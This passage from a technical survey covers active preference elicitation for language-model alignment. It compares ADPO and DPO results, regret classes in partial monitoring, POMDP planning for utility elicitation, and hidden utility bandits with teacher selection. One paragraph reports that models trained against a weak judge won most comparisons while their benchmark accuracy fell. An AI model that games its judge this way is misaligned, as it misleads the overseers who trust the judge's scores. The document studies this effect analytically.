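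Ji and colleagues tested a practical method, ADPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model and a dataset of about 62,000 labelled comparisons. It builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the language model directly on comparisons and uses the change in each response's log-probability since the start of training as that response's reward. ADPO requests a label if the model predicts a reward gap below 1.5, without using an ellipsoid. If the predicted gap is larger, it trains on the model's own prediction as if an annotator had given it. (The paper's formula mistakenly reverses this condition.) The table gives the average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them.

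| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8k (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 | 40.36 | 27.90 |
| DPO, stopped part-way | 35,700 | 58.60 | 41.41 | 30.17 |
| DPO, all the data | 62,000 | 58.66 | 41.88 | 29.72 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 | 45.52 | 28.51 |
| ADPO without the model's own labels | 38,000 | 58.46 | 41.39 | 29.26 |

ADPO did slightly better than DPO with about half the labels, but this is weak evidence that choosing which labels to request helps. Ordinary DPO did almost as well after 35,700 labels as after 62,000, so the remaining labels were hardly needed. When Ji and colleagues removed the model's own labels and kept only the selection, ADPO's average score fell below that of DPO stopped part-way. ADPO's gain over DPO also comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. On the other five benchmarks, ADPO averages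 61.7 and DPO 62.0. None of the benchmarks measures how much annotators like the responses, which is what the labels were meant to capture.

A small predicted gap is also different from a large u. After thousands of labels, a model may predict with confidence that two responses are equally good, and ADPO would still ask an annotator to choose between them, though the choice would be random. In the example from Das and colleagues, the agent predicts a large gap in the wrong direction for the unusual prompt. ADPO would not ask for a label there and would train the model on its own mistake. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover ADPO.

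*Random Is Hard to Beat* measures the benefit of selection more directly, by comparing it with random choice. The models had between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, the tasks were harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and the judges that supplied the preferences ranged from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. At each step the model wrote several responses to each prompt. The active method kept the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted reward gap. ADPO queries pairs with small predicted gaps, so the two methods make nearly opposite choices even though both are called uncertainty-based selection.

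The active method had no consistent advantage. When a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained with a strong reward model as judge, it beat its starting point 50% to 60% of the time, whether pairs were chosen actively or at random. Each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long with the active method. Active selection helped prevent collapse in one fragile case, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters trained for harmlessness. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks changed by less than half a point with active selection, but fell by 9.6 or 12.4 points with random selection, depending on the judge, and varied enormously between random-selection runs.

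In runs with the weakest judge, models sometimes won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. They had learned what the judge preferred, which was a poor guide to quality. Choosing better questions cannot fix this if the teacher's answers are systematically wrong.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* argues that choosing pairs actively brought no benefit because a pretrained model's own responses to a prompt are already relevant, so random pairs are informative. This explanation is plausible and fits the results from Das and colleagues, who found large savings with an old, small model and with a pool they had deliberately filled with close pairs. But the paper tested only one active method, which has no confidence ellipsoid, and used no human annotators or models above 7 billion parameters.

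Other recent papers report methods that need less data. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) treats training as a contextual dueling bandit and uses *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a reward function from its belief and acts as if that function were true. It reports better sample efficiency than existing methods. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports better alignment from less data across several families of models, and finds that a comparison that helps one model may harm another. If so, a small set of comparisons selected with one model may not suit the next. *ActiveDPO* (2025) criticises the methods with guarantees for either assuming a linear reward or not using the language model itself to select the data. The linear assumption is easiest to defend when the features stay fixed, but in practice training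 changes them.

### When the informative action is not the one that pays

Ji and colleagues count regret and labels separately. An agent that gives up a turn to ask a teacher has to add them together, because both reduce the same utility. *Partial monitoring* is a general theory of such problems. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) describes a game by two matrices. For action i and outcome j, the loss matrix gives what the agent loses and the feedback matrix gives what it sees. In an ordinary bandit the two matrices are the same, as *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) notes. In the fruit problem they are very different, since the agent gains utility only by pulling levers and learns about the utility function only by asking.

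Every finite game falls into one of four classes according to its *minimax regret*, the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can achieve. Others had proved most of this classification, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof. The examples in the table are versions of the fruit problem.

| Minimax regret | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One action is best whatever the truth is | The agent knows which lever gives the better fruit |
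| Order √T | The agent can compare rival actions using only actions that are about as good | The agent sees the utility of each fruit it receives |
| Order T^(2/3) | The agent can compare them only with the help of actions that cost more | Pulls show nothing, and each noisy answer costs a turn |
| Order T | No combination of actions lets the agent compare them | Pulls show nothing, and no teacher is available |

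Games in the √T class are *locally observable*. Games in both the √T and T^(2/3) classes are *globally observable*, meaning the agent can estimate the difference between any two actions that might be best if it is willing to take worse actions to get the information. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) explains the difference between the classes by how much regret the agent incurs when it gathers information. In a locally observable game, this regret is at most proportional to the remaining error in the agent's estimates, so it falls as the agent learns. In a game that is only globally observable, the agent may incur a constant amount of regret each time.

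A short calculation shows where the power 2/3 comes from. Suppose an agent asks k questions, losing c units of utility on each, and then pulls the better-looking lever for the rest of its T turns. After k noisy answers it cannot reliably detect a utility gap smaller than about 1/√k. In the worst case the gap is about that size and the agent picks the wrong lever, so it loses about T/√k. The total loss, ck + T/√k, is lowest when k = (T/2c)^(2/3), which makes the loss proportional to T^(2/3). If c = 5, the agent should ask about 22 questions in 1,000 turns and lose about 320. In a million turns it should ask about 2,150 and lose about 32,000. The loss grows about a hundredfold when the number of turns grows a thousandfold, whereas it would grow about 32-fold if it were proportional to √T.

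Regret therefore grows as T^(2/3) when acting reveals nothing about the hidden utility, each teacher query adds at least some fixed amount to the regret, and the gap between the best actions may be arbitrarily small compared with the noise in the answers. If any of these conditions fails, the agent can do better.

If the agent knows that the gap is 6 and the expert never errs, one question is enough and the regret stays constant however long the agent acts. The bounds from Ji and colleagues are similar, since they also assume a minimum gap. If each label has cost c, their agent's total label cost is about cd²/Δ². An agent that never learns loses about ΔT if its typical mistake lowers utility by Δ. If an agent can choose either approach, its worst case is the gap at which these two losses are equal, at about (cd²)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The same power of T therefore appears when labels have a cost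 and the gap can take any value. Ji and colleagues also mention a 2023 analysis by Tucker and coauthors, which proves a regret bound of order T^(2/3) for bandits in which observing the reward has a cost.

Regret of order √T is possible if the comparison is a by-product of acting. When a user receives two responses and clicks on the better one, the agent gets information without using up a turn. As the agent learns, both responses can be close to the best.

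The agent can also do worse. Suppose it can decline to pull a lever, which has a utility of 0, and the apple and banana are worth either 3 and 1 or −1 and −3. A teacher who compares only the two fruits gives the same answers in both cases, so the agent never learns whether to pull at all. However it divides its turns between pulling and declining, it loses at least 0.75 per turn on average in one of the two cases. These comparisons don't determine the constant added to both fruits' utilities, and this moves the problem from the T^(2/3) class to the linear one.

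These classes carry over to problems with contexts. *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring* (2020) proves upper bounds of order √T and T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, for contextual games with linear rewards. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) gives bounds with matching rates, and constants that depend on the game, when the losses need not follow a fixed distribution. These rates describe how regret grows over a long period, so they can't be used to decide whether an agent with three turns left should ask.

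### What the bandit model leaves out

Assuming that actions do not affect later contexts is reasonable for prompts from unrelated users, but in a conversation the user's next message depends on the last response. A response with lower immediate utility may lead the user to give information that makes later responses much better, but an agent that maximises the utility of each response separately would not choose that response.

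Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to Markov decision processes by having the annotator compare two whole sequences of actions by their total reward. They get similar bounds when the agent knows the transition probabilities. But longer sequences widen the range of possible totals, which makes the exponential factor in the bounds worse. The agent also still learns from comparisons collected beforehand, so it does not decide in the middle of a sequence whether to ask.

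The stopping rules in these algorithms are also crude. The threshold in APPO depends on Δ and the number of features but not on the number of rounds left, so the agent will request a label in the last round even though it can never use the answer. The agent also has only one teacher, whose choice rule it knows, and no way to weigh an accurate, expensive teacher against a cheap, careless one. One could add teachers as actions, but the agent would then have to plan which answers to request and in what order.

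In *A Markovian Formalism for Active Querying*, Ijju (2023) moves towards such planning by modelling the questioning as a partially observable process. The state consists of the data collected and the current reward function, the actions are queries, and the reward measures how much a query helps the agent learn. The robot's own task remains a separate process, so the model does not determine when the robot should stop working to ask.

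## The problem as a partially observable decision process

Ijju's process covers only the questioning. Boutilier puts the questions and the decision they serve into a single POMDP. A system has to make one decision for a user, such as which flat to recommend, and may question the user first. The model has five parts:

- The hidden state is the user's utility function u, which gives each of n outcomes a utility between 0 and 1. It never changes.
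- The actions are queries and decisions. A query leaves the state as it was. A decision leads to each outcome with a known probability and ends the process.
- The observations are the user's answers, which are wrong with a small fixed probability.
- The reward is −c(q) for a query q, and the expected utility under u for a decision.
- The discount factor γ multiplies everything that comes after a query.

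Discounting also penalizes asking, because each question delays the decision. In one of Boutilier's experiments, each query carries a penalty of 0.01 and γ is 0.95. Delaying a decision worth 0.8 by one question therefore loses another 0.04, four times the query penalty.

### Valuing a question by the questions it makes possible

Let V(P) be the expected reward of an ideal system whose belief is P, and let Pᵣ be its belief after answer r. The *Bellman equation* defines V in terms of itself:

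V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [−c(q) + γ Σᵣ P(r | q) V(Pᵣ)] }.

The system either makes the best decision now or asks the best question and continues from the new belief. Myopic EVOI uses the same formula but replaces V(Pᵣ) with the value of deciding immediately. With V(Pᵣ), a question's value includes the value of any later question that its answer makes worth asking.

In the example with two flats, the first is worth 0.6 for certain, and the second is worth 1 to a client who minds neither stairs nor noise and 0 to anyone else. Suppose each question reduces the total reward by 0.02 and there is no discounting. If the client has said that stairs are fine, asking about noise is worth −0.02 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.78, compared with 0.6 for deciding now, so V is 0.78 at that belief. Before either question, asking about stairs is worth −0.02 + 0.5 × 0.78 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.67,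 which is also more than 0.6. The myopic calculation uses 0.6 instead of 0.78, which gives the question about stairs a value of 0.58, or 0.02 less than deciding now.

### Why standard solvers fail

If there are finitely many possible utility functions, a solver can work with complete plans, such as "ask about stairs, then about noise if the answer is favourable, then decide". It stores each plan as an *alpha-vector*, a list of the plan's values under each possible utility function. A plan's value at a belief is the average of its list, weighted by the belief, so it is a straight line (or a flat surface) when plotted against the belief. V is the highest of these lines or surfaces at each belief, which makes it convex.

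The number of plans grows rapidly with the number of questions allowed. With seven decisions and ten yes-or-no questions, there are 497 plans with at most one question, about 2.5 million with at most two and about 60 trillion with at most three. Solvers discard plans that are never best, but too many may remain. *Point-based* solvers limit the number by keeping only plans that are best for at least one belief in a chosen set.

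In Boutilier's problem, utilities are continuous, so there are infinitely many possible utility functions and a plan's values under them no longer fit in a finite list. There are also infinitely many standard gambles to choose from.

One solution is to make the hidden state finite. Hui and Boutilier (2008), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, suggest grouping previously elicited utility functions into a few user types, so that the system only has to infer the user's type. They also warn that people find gambles with precise probabilities hard to assess, which matters for a method that asks about such gambles.

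In the 2002 paper, Boutilier keeps the utilities continuous and approximates the value of each type of query with a quadratic function. The function takes 2n + 1 inputs: l and the lower and upper bounds of a uniform belief about each outcome's utility. Each training step picks a belief and a query, computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the current approximations, and moves the quadratic towards the result. Training starts with plans that consist of one question followed by a decision, because their values can be calculated exactly.

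The system also has to search for the best l. A query's value is not always concave in l, although Boutilier states that it is and that any peak the search finds is therefore the highest one. In the earlier example with a strategy worth 0.6 and an outcome whose utility is uniform between 0 and 1, the value of asking is flat up to l = 0.2 and then rises to its peak at l = 0.6, so a search that follows the slope from l = 0.1 would not move.

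### What the experiments showed

The smallest test problem had four outcomes, six decisions, a query cost of 0.08 and a 3% error rate. Boutilier ran 64,000 initial updates in 83 seconds, then another 160,000 in about 3.3 hours. The average *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, was about 0.025. A problem with 20 outcomes and 30 decisions needed 0.57 seconds per full update, or about 38 hours for 240,000 updates. All this computation happens before the interview with a user begins. Choosing a question during the interview took a few hundredths of a second.

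A third problem involved bidding for four goods in separate auctions, with three possible bids for each, which gives 81 decisions and 16 outcomes. Boutilier reports only the Bellman error for this problem.

A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee good questions. In the example with six outcomes in a ring and one safe outcome, the error was also about 0.025, but the query cost was only 0.02. The approximation was therefore too coarse to determine whether one more question was worth asking. Boutilier reports that the system often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions, and sometimes kept asking about a utility when it already had enough information to decide. He blames the quadratic approximation. The paper leaves a systematic comparison with the myopic strategy to a longer version.

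### An error in the value of mixed beliefs

The approximation covers beliefs with a single uniform component, but noisy answers produce mixtures. Proposition 1 in Boutilier's paper is meant to bridge the gap. It states that if a belief is a mixture of components θ₁ and θ₂ with weights α₁ and α₂, the value of a query is the same mixture of its values:

Q(α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂) = α₁Q(θ₁) + α₂Q(θ₂).

The proposition is false. A counterexample is a system that must finally choose an apple or a banana. Under component θ₁ it is certain that the apple is worth 8 and the banana 2, and under θ₂ it is certain of the reverse. It can ask only about pears, which it cannot choose, and asking reduces its utility by 0.5. Under either component the system already knows which fruit is better, so asking and then choosing is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. According to the proposition, asking is also worth 7.5 when the two components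 are equally probable. But the answer about pears leaves the system as unsure as before, so its choice has an expected value of 5 and asking is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

The mistake is in the second line of the proof, which replaces the value of the mixed belief after an answer with the average of the components' values. That average is computed as if the system could make a different choice under each component, but the system doesn't know which component is true. Because V is convex, the average is never less than the value of the mixed belief, so the proposition's formula gives an upper bound on the value of a query.

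Part of the result still holds. The values of a decision and of any fixed plan of questions and decisions are linear in the belief. The proposition also holds when, after each answer, the same plan is best for every component. A correct method for mixtures would average each plan's value over the components before picking the best plan.

Boutilier's system scores decisions correctly but can overvalue questions, which would encourage the surplus questions he observed. The flaw also weakens the example in which his method beats the myopic one. In that example, the prior is a mixture of six components, and the best decision under each is worth 0.95. With exact component values and no discount, the formula gives every question a value of 0.93, even a useless one, compared with 0.75 for the safe decision. The system would therefore start by asking a question even if none of them helped. It may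 have found useful questions only because a separate rule limited it to those with enough probability on both sides of l. The argument for planning ahead still holds, because a plan that uses error-free answers to identify the pair really is worth about 0.90.

### What a fixed hidden state makes easier

When the hidden state never changes and the actions do not change anything else, the order of the answers does not affect the belief. With three yes-or-no questions, the roughly 60 million possible sequences of ten questions and answers lead to at most 3,003 different beliefs. A planner can therefore merge all the sequences that differ only in order.

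A fixed hidden state can also keep the belief compact. *Structured Parameter Elicitation* (Ko, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) considers a telephone booking system that must learn ten preferences with ten possible values each. There are ten billion combinations, but if the preferences are independent, the system needs only 100 probabilities. Ko and colleagues prove that if the belief starts as a product of separate factors, it remains one as long as the rest of the state is visible and each observation depends on the preferences in only one factor. When hidden variables change over time, they usually become dependent on each other.

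The condition on observations rules out many ordinary comparisons. For example, a choice between a clean restaurant with mild food and a dirty one with spicy food depends on two weights at once, so the answer makes those weights dependent in the belief. Asking about one feature at a time avoids this.

Ko and colleagues compared their solver with SARSOP, a leading general-purpose solver, on simulated booking dialogues. On a problem with 2,401 combinations of preferences, SARSOP reached an average reward of 11.3 after about two hours. The factored solver reached 25.8 in half an hour, and a version that also used symmetry reached 27.5 in two seconds. SARSOP could not load a problem with about ten million combinations, which the symmetric version solved to a reasonable standard in about two minutes.

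### What stays hard

Planning in a general POMDP is *PSPACE-complete* even when the agent knows all the probabilities, a 1987 result described in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022). This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though solving them may take exponential time. Restricting the agent to policies without memory still leaves an NP-hard problem, and such an agent would be useless here because it could not remember the teachers' answers.

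Planning can still be hard when the hidden state never changes. In a *latent MDP*, one MDP is drawn at random from a list at the start, and the agent is not told which. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) reports that exact planning in this model is also PSPACE-hard. An agent with a hidden reward function faces a latent MDP in which only the rewards differ, so its problem may be easier than the worst case in the proof.

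Research from 2026 on *multi-environment POMDPs*, in which the agent is in one of several POMDPs and does not know which, marks the boundary more precisely. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives an exact algorithm that needs only polynomial memory. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) shows that the problem drops to NP-complete when all transitions and observations are deterministic, as they would be with error-free teachers in a predictable world. It becomes PSPACE-complete again if the agent is unsure how often an observation reveals the true state, which resembles not knowing how reliable a teacher is. These results concern solving the hardest cases exactly as problems grow, so they do not rule out good approximate plans for a particular interview.

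### Treating interchangeable goals alike

*The Permutable POMDP* (Doshi and Roy, 2008) uses symmetry to make planning faster. Its agent must find out which of several things a user wants, such as a CD or television. If it is 90% sure of one of them, the best type of action should be the same whichever one it is. So the agent can sort the probabilities in its belief from highest to lowest, look up the best type of action for the sorted list, and apply it to the corresponding item. With ten possible goals, one sorted belief stands for up to 3.6 million unsorted ones.

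This loses nothing if relabelling the goals, along with the matching actions and answers, leaves every reward, transition probability and answer probability unchanged. This condition requires that every mistake reduce the reward by the same amount and that the agent be equally likely to mishear any goal as any other.

Doshi and Roy tested problems with 5 to 50 goals. A general question got a correct answer half the time, and a request for confirmation got one 80% of the time. The reward was 100 for acting on the right goal and -200 for acting on a wrong one. The symmetric method achieved about the same median reward as a standard point-based solver and ran orders of magnitude faster. When both methods were limited to 100 beliefs, the standard solver got worse as the number of goals grew, while the symmetric method stayed near the optimum with only 11 beliefs.

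The method suits an agent that must identify one correct request, but it is a poor fit when outcomes vary in value, because recommending the second-best flat is a much smaller mistake than recommending the worst.

### Planning by simulation

Instead of calculating V for every belief in advance, an agent can plan from its current belief and plan again after each step. Silver and Veness, in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, do this with an algorithm called POMCP. It represents the belief by particles and needs only a simulator that returns a reward, an observation and a next state for any action. The simulations build a tree whose branches are sequences of actions and observations. Each simulation has four stages:

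1. Draw a particle at random from the belief and treat it as the truth.
2. Move down the tree. At each history h, take the action a with the highest V(ha) + c√(ln N(h) / N(ha)), where V(ha) is the average return of earlier simulations that took this action, N counts visits and c is a constant. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it and finish the simulation with a *rollout*, which chooses actions at random or by a simple rule.
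4. Add up the discounted rewards and update the averages along the path.

After thousands of simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return. It then follows the branch of the tree that matches the real observation, and the particles that reached this branch become its new belief.

In the fruit problem with three turns left and an error-free expert, half the particles have "apple 8, banana 2" and half the reverse. The simulator uses the particle to calculate rewards, but the tree branches only on what the agent would see. Both kinds of particle reach the history "pulled the first lever, saw an apple", so later pulls average 5 there, and pulling on all three turns is worth 15. Only particles in which apples are better reach the history "asked, heard 'apples'". From there, the search converges on pulling the first lever twice, for a total of 16. These averages include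 the value of asking, so the algorithm doesn't calculate EVOI separately.

However, the advantage of asking appears only once the search has explored the choices that follow the expert's answer. If the rollouts pull levers at random, they don't use the answer, so asking at first appears to be worth only 10. An agent that stops its search early will therefore tend to ask too little. Silver and Veness prove that the estimates converge to the true values for problems of finite length if the belief is correct and c is suitable.

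They tested POMCP on RockSample, in which a rover must find out which rocks are valuable and collect them. The rocks' values are fixed but hidden. With 247,808 states and one second per action, POMCP earned 20.0, against 21.6 for SARSOP after about 1,000 seconds of advance computation. With 7.4 million states, too many for the older solvers, POMCP earned 15.3, and rollouts without a tree earned 7.6. On a version of the game Battleship, however, POMCP did only slightly better than rollouts alone.

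Particles can also run out, because the agent discards those whose simulated observations do not match the real ones. Silver and Veness add altered copies of the surviving particles. An agent with a fixed hidden utility function also needs a step like this.

### Continuous questions and answers

POMCP fails if a teacher can answer with any number, such as a rating of 6.31. No two simulated answers are the same, so every simulation starts a new branch and the tree never grows past the first answer. Questions chosen from a continuous range cause the same problem. *Progressive widening* limits a point in the tree to kNᵅ branches after N visits, where k and α are constants. With k = 3 and α = 0.5, a point has at most 30 branches after 100 visits and 300 after 10,000. Once a point reaches its limit, the search reuses its existing branches.

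Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, show that with widening alone, each answer's branch contains only the one particle that produced it, so the search plans the following steps as if the agent knew the hidden state. They prove that a version of this algorithm converges to the *QMDP* value, the value the agent would have if the state became visible after one step.

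A QMDP agent never gives up reward to gain information. With three turns left in the fruit problem, QMDP values pulling a lever at 5 + 8 + 8 = 21 and asking at 0 + 8 + 8 = 16, because it assumes that the agent will learn which fruit is better either way. Boutilier's false proposition also assumes that uncertainty disappears after one step, but only when that step is a question, because in his model a decision ends the process. His system therefore asks too readily.

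To fix this, Sunberg and Kochenderfer's POMCPOW weights the particles. When a simulation reaches an existing branch for an answer, it adds the current particle there, weighted by the probability (or probability density) of that answer under the particle. It then draws a particle from the branch with probability proportional to weight and continues the simulation from that particle. This requires a formula for the probability of each answer, which the Boltzmann rule provides for comparisons.

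They compared POMCPOW with several alternatives, allowing one second of computation per step. One alternative was PFT-DPW, which they also developed and which updates a whole set of particles at each branch. Another was DESPOT, which plans with a small number of random scenarios.

| Method | Light Dark | Sub Hunt | Multilane |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMCPOW | 56.1 | 69.2 | 30.9 |
| PFT-DPW | 57.2 | 77.4 | 21.4 |
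| Widening without weights | −7.3 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| DESPOT | −6.8 | 26.8 | 36.0 |

In Light Dark, the agent must stop at a target but can measure its position accurately only somewhere else, so it has to make a detour. In Sub Hunt, it can locate an enemy submarine with sonar, but doing so alerts the enemy. The weighted methods did far better on both of these tasks, where the agent must give something up to get information. DESPOT did best on Multilane, where a car learns about other drivers just by watching them. Ordinary POMCP with the observations divided into a few bins did even better than the weighted methods on Light Dark, with 61.1, but not on Sub Hunt, where each observation has eight measurements.

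An agent that asks for comparisons gets one of only two answers, so its search doesn't need widening over answers. It may still need widening over questions, such as gambles with any probability l. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say that better ways of choosing continuous actions would improve their method. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) offers a way to guide which new actions the search adds, and gives convergence guarantees for a related algorithm.

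### Skipping observations that are not worth the computation

*Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) uses the value of information to save computation during planning. Its algorithm, VOIMCP, includes two versions of every action in the search tree, one that branches on the observation and one that ignores it. The search is biased toward ignoring the observation unless using it raises the expected value by more than a fraction κ. With fewer branches, the search can go deeper with the same number of simulations.

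They prove that, with d steps left and rewards between −R and R, this loses at most κR(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)². The guarantee is weak unless κ is very small. With γ = 0.95, κ = 0.05 and many steps left, the bound is about 20R, which is the most any policy could earn in total. If κ shrinks suitably as the search proceeds, the loss tends to zero.

A relative threshold depends on the constant added to the rewards, although Laouar and colleagues describe it as independent of the problem's reward structure. In the fruit problem with three turns left, using the expert's answer raises the value from 15 to 16, an increase of more than 5%. If every turn, including one spent asking, gave an extra reward of 100, the values would be 315 and 316. The best policy would be the same, but with κ = 0.05 the search would ignore the answer.

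VOIMCP earned the highest average reward on three benchmarks with large observation spaces, each tested in 1,000 trials with 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision. The algorithm that did worst on all three gave a bonus to actions with unpredictable observations, which was meant to encourage information gathering. But unpredictable observations can be irrelevant to the reward, like the answers about items C and D that mutual information favoured.

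These gains may not carry over to an agent that questions teachers. A comparison has only two possible answers, so ignoring them saves little, whereas one benchmark had about 1.5 million possible observations. Laouar and colleagues also warn that the search can keep ignoring observations even when they are valuable, if the simulations don't reveal their value. This could happen with questions to a teacher, because random rollouts don't use the answers.

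## Hidden utility bandits: acting or asking at each step

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the bandit and the POMDP together in a model they call the *hidden utility bandit* (HUB). They published a revised version of the paper in 2026. The agent chooses among arms, as in a bandit, but it also has to plan its questions, as in a POMDP. The fruit problem is a small HUB. The full definition has seven parts:

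- a set of N items, such as kinds of fruit
- a utility function U, which gives each item a utility between two limits, u_min and u_max
- K arms, each with a fixed probability distribution over the items
- M teachers, each with a rationality parameter β
- a cost f for asking each teacher
- a *query profile* Q, which gives the probability that each pair of items comes up when the agent asks a question
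- a discount factor γ

The agent knows all of this except U and the arms' distributions. On each turn it either pulls an arm or picks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees an item and receives that item's utility without seeing the number. If it picks a teacher, it sees a pair drawn from Q and the teacher's opinion on which item is better, and it incurs the teacher's cost. The agent tries to maximise the expected discounted sum of utilities, minus the costs. Even when a teacher's cost is zero, asking uses a turn on which the agent could have earned utility by pulling an arm.

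All the teachers share one utility function and follow the Boltzmann rule. The agent chooses which teacher to ask but not the question. Barnett and colleagues made the same simplification to study the choice of teacher on its own.

### What a pull reveals

Pulling an arm gives the agent information about the arm but none about utility. If a hundred pulls yield eighty apples, the agent knows that the arm mostly yields apples, but not whether apples are worth having. A teacher's answer provides information about utility but not about the arms. The agent needs both kinds of information because the expected utility of arm k is Σᵢ U(i)Dᵏ(i), where U(i) is the utility of item i and Dᵏ(i) is the probability that the arm yields it. If the agent already knew U, it would know how much utility it earned from each pull, and the HUB would be an ordinary multi-armed bandit.

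This separation makes the belief much easier to store. With three items, three arms, ten possible values for each utility, and arm probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 1,000 utility functions and 66 possible distributions for each arm, or about 287 million combinations. But no single observation depends on both U and an arm's distribution, or on two arms' distributions. If the agent's beliefs about U and each arm's distribution start out independent, they stay independent, for the reason Ko and colleagues gave. The agent then needs to store only 1,000 + 3 × 66 = 1,198 probabilities.

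To plan, Freedman and colleagues convert the HUB into a POMDP, the *HUB-POMDP*. Its state, which never changes, consists of U and all the arm distributions. The actions are the arms and the teachers. The reward for a pull is the arm's expected utility rather than the utility of the item drawn, which leaves the expected total the same. The reward for a question is −f. After a pull, the agent observes item i with probability Dᵏ(i). After a question, it observes the pair (i, j) and a preference for i with probability Q(i, j) Pr(i ≻ j).

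The paper is inconsistent about the sign of f. The definition of the HUB adds f to the agent's total, the HUB-POMDP subtracts it, and the costs in the experiments are negative numbers. With those costs, the HUB-POMDP as written would reward the agent for asking teachers. In the experiments, the agent asked less as costs rose, so the program presumably used the correct sign.

### Recommending conferences

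The conference example is a HUB with three arms, named ICLR, ICML and AAAI. Freedman and colleagues chose the figures arbitrarily. If application, benchmark and theory papers are worth 8, 5 and 1 to the student, the expected relevance of a paper is 6.6 at ICLR, 5.6 at ICML and 3.2 at AAAI. If application papers are worth 6 instead of 8, ICML ranks above ICLR.

The flip comes at 6.33. More generally, if A, B and T are the values of application, benchmark and theory papers, ICLR beats ICML when

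A − B > (B − T)/3.

This choice depends only on the ratio of the two gaps, so the agent can make it without knowing the constant or the scale, which comparisons don't determine.

The student can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but the student reads no paper on a day spent asking. Freedman and colleagues expect Professor 2 to sometimes be a better choice than Professor 3, because Professor 3's answers reveal only the order of the paper types.

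But the agent can usually choose well from the order alone. Suppose it starts out believing that each score is independently and uniformly distributed from 0 to 10, and already knows which papers each conference publishes. Once it learns that applications beat benchmarks and benchmarks beat theory, its mean estimates are 7.5, 5 and 2.5. ICLR is then worth 6.5 and ICML 5.5, so the agent picks ICLR. This choice is wrong a quarter of the time, usually by a little, and the average loss from not knowing the gaps is 0.125 per turn. With γ = 0.99, all present and future turns together count as 100 turns, so complete knowledge of the gaps is worth about 12.5. That is less than the value of two papers, so the agent should give up one turn for this knowledge but not two. Professor 2 would need tens of thousands of turns to supply it, so an agent that plans well would never ask Professor 2 here.

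### Exploring first and acting afterwards

The simplest solution in the paper is *naive HUB inference*. For T turns, the agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to pull a random arm or ask about a random pair. It then does the following:

1. Estimate each arm's distribution from the items it yielded.
2. Convert one chosen teacher's answers into utilities by inverting the choice rule and giving the worst item the lowest possible utility.
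3. Pull the arm with the highest estimated utility on every remaining turn.

Freedman and colleagues chose this method to represent the usual practice in RLHF, where developers also collect the comparisons first.

They prove that the estimates converge to the true values as T grows. The theorem needs more conditions than they state. The chosen teacher must have a positive, finite β, every pair must come up, and the worst item's utility must equal u_min. Even then, the algorithm multiplies each item's gap above the worst item by u_max/(u_max − u_min) before adding u_min, which is right only if u_min is zero. With limits of 1 and 8, perfect data on utilities of 8, 5 and 1 would produce estimates of 9, 5.6 and 1. The mistake stretches all the gaps by the same factor, so the agent still ranks the arms correctly.

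In the experiments, the chosen teacher was Professor 2. That is a severe handicap. After n answers about a pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

1 / (β√(nP(1 − P))),

where P is the probability that the teacher prefers the better item. With T = 200, the agent asks about 100 questions, or 33 for each of the three pairs. The standard error is then about 35, while the largest true gap in the example is 7. The agent would put even application and theory papers in the right order only about 58% of the time. The published pseudocode makes matters worse, since it asks a random professor each time and then uses only the answers from Professor 2, which leaves about 11 per pair. The main text describes the agent as asking only the chosen teacher.

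### Active Teacher Selection

*Active Teacher Selection* (ATS) solves the HUB-POMDP with POMCPOW, the tree search with weighted particles, and replans at each step, with no separate exploration phase. The agent asks a question when a branch that starts with one has the highest estimated value. Each teacher is a separate action, so the same search also decides whom to ask. Freedman and colleagues regard Barnett and colleagues' rule, which looks one answer ahead, as an approximation to this longer planning.

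Their main addition is a rollout designed for the HUB. They compared three versions: one takes random actions, one pulls random arms, and one finds the best arm under the current belief and keeps pulling it. The best-arm version earned the most on the conference problems. In the fruit problem with three turns left, rollouts with random pulls at first give asking a value of only 10. A best-arm rollout uses the expert's answer, so it immediately gives the correct value of 0 + 8 + 8 = 16.

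A best-arm rollout never asks anything, though, so a question at the edge of the tree gets its myopic value. If two answers are useful only together, like those about stairs and noise in the example with two flats, the search finds their value only if the tree is deep enough to contain both questions.

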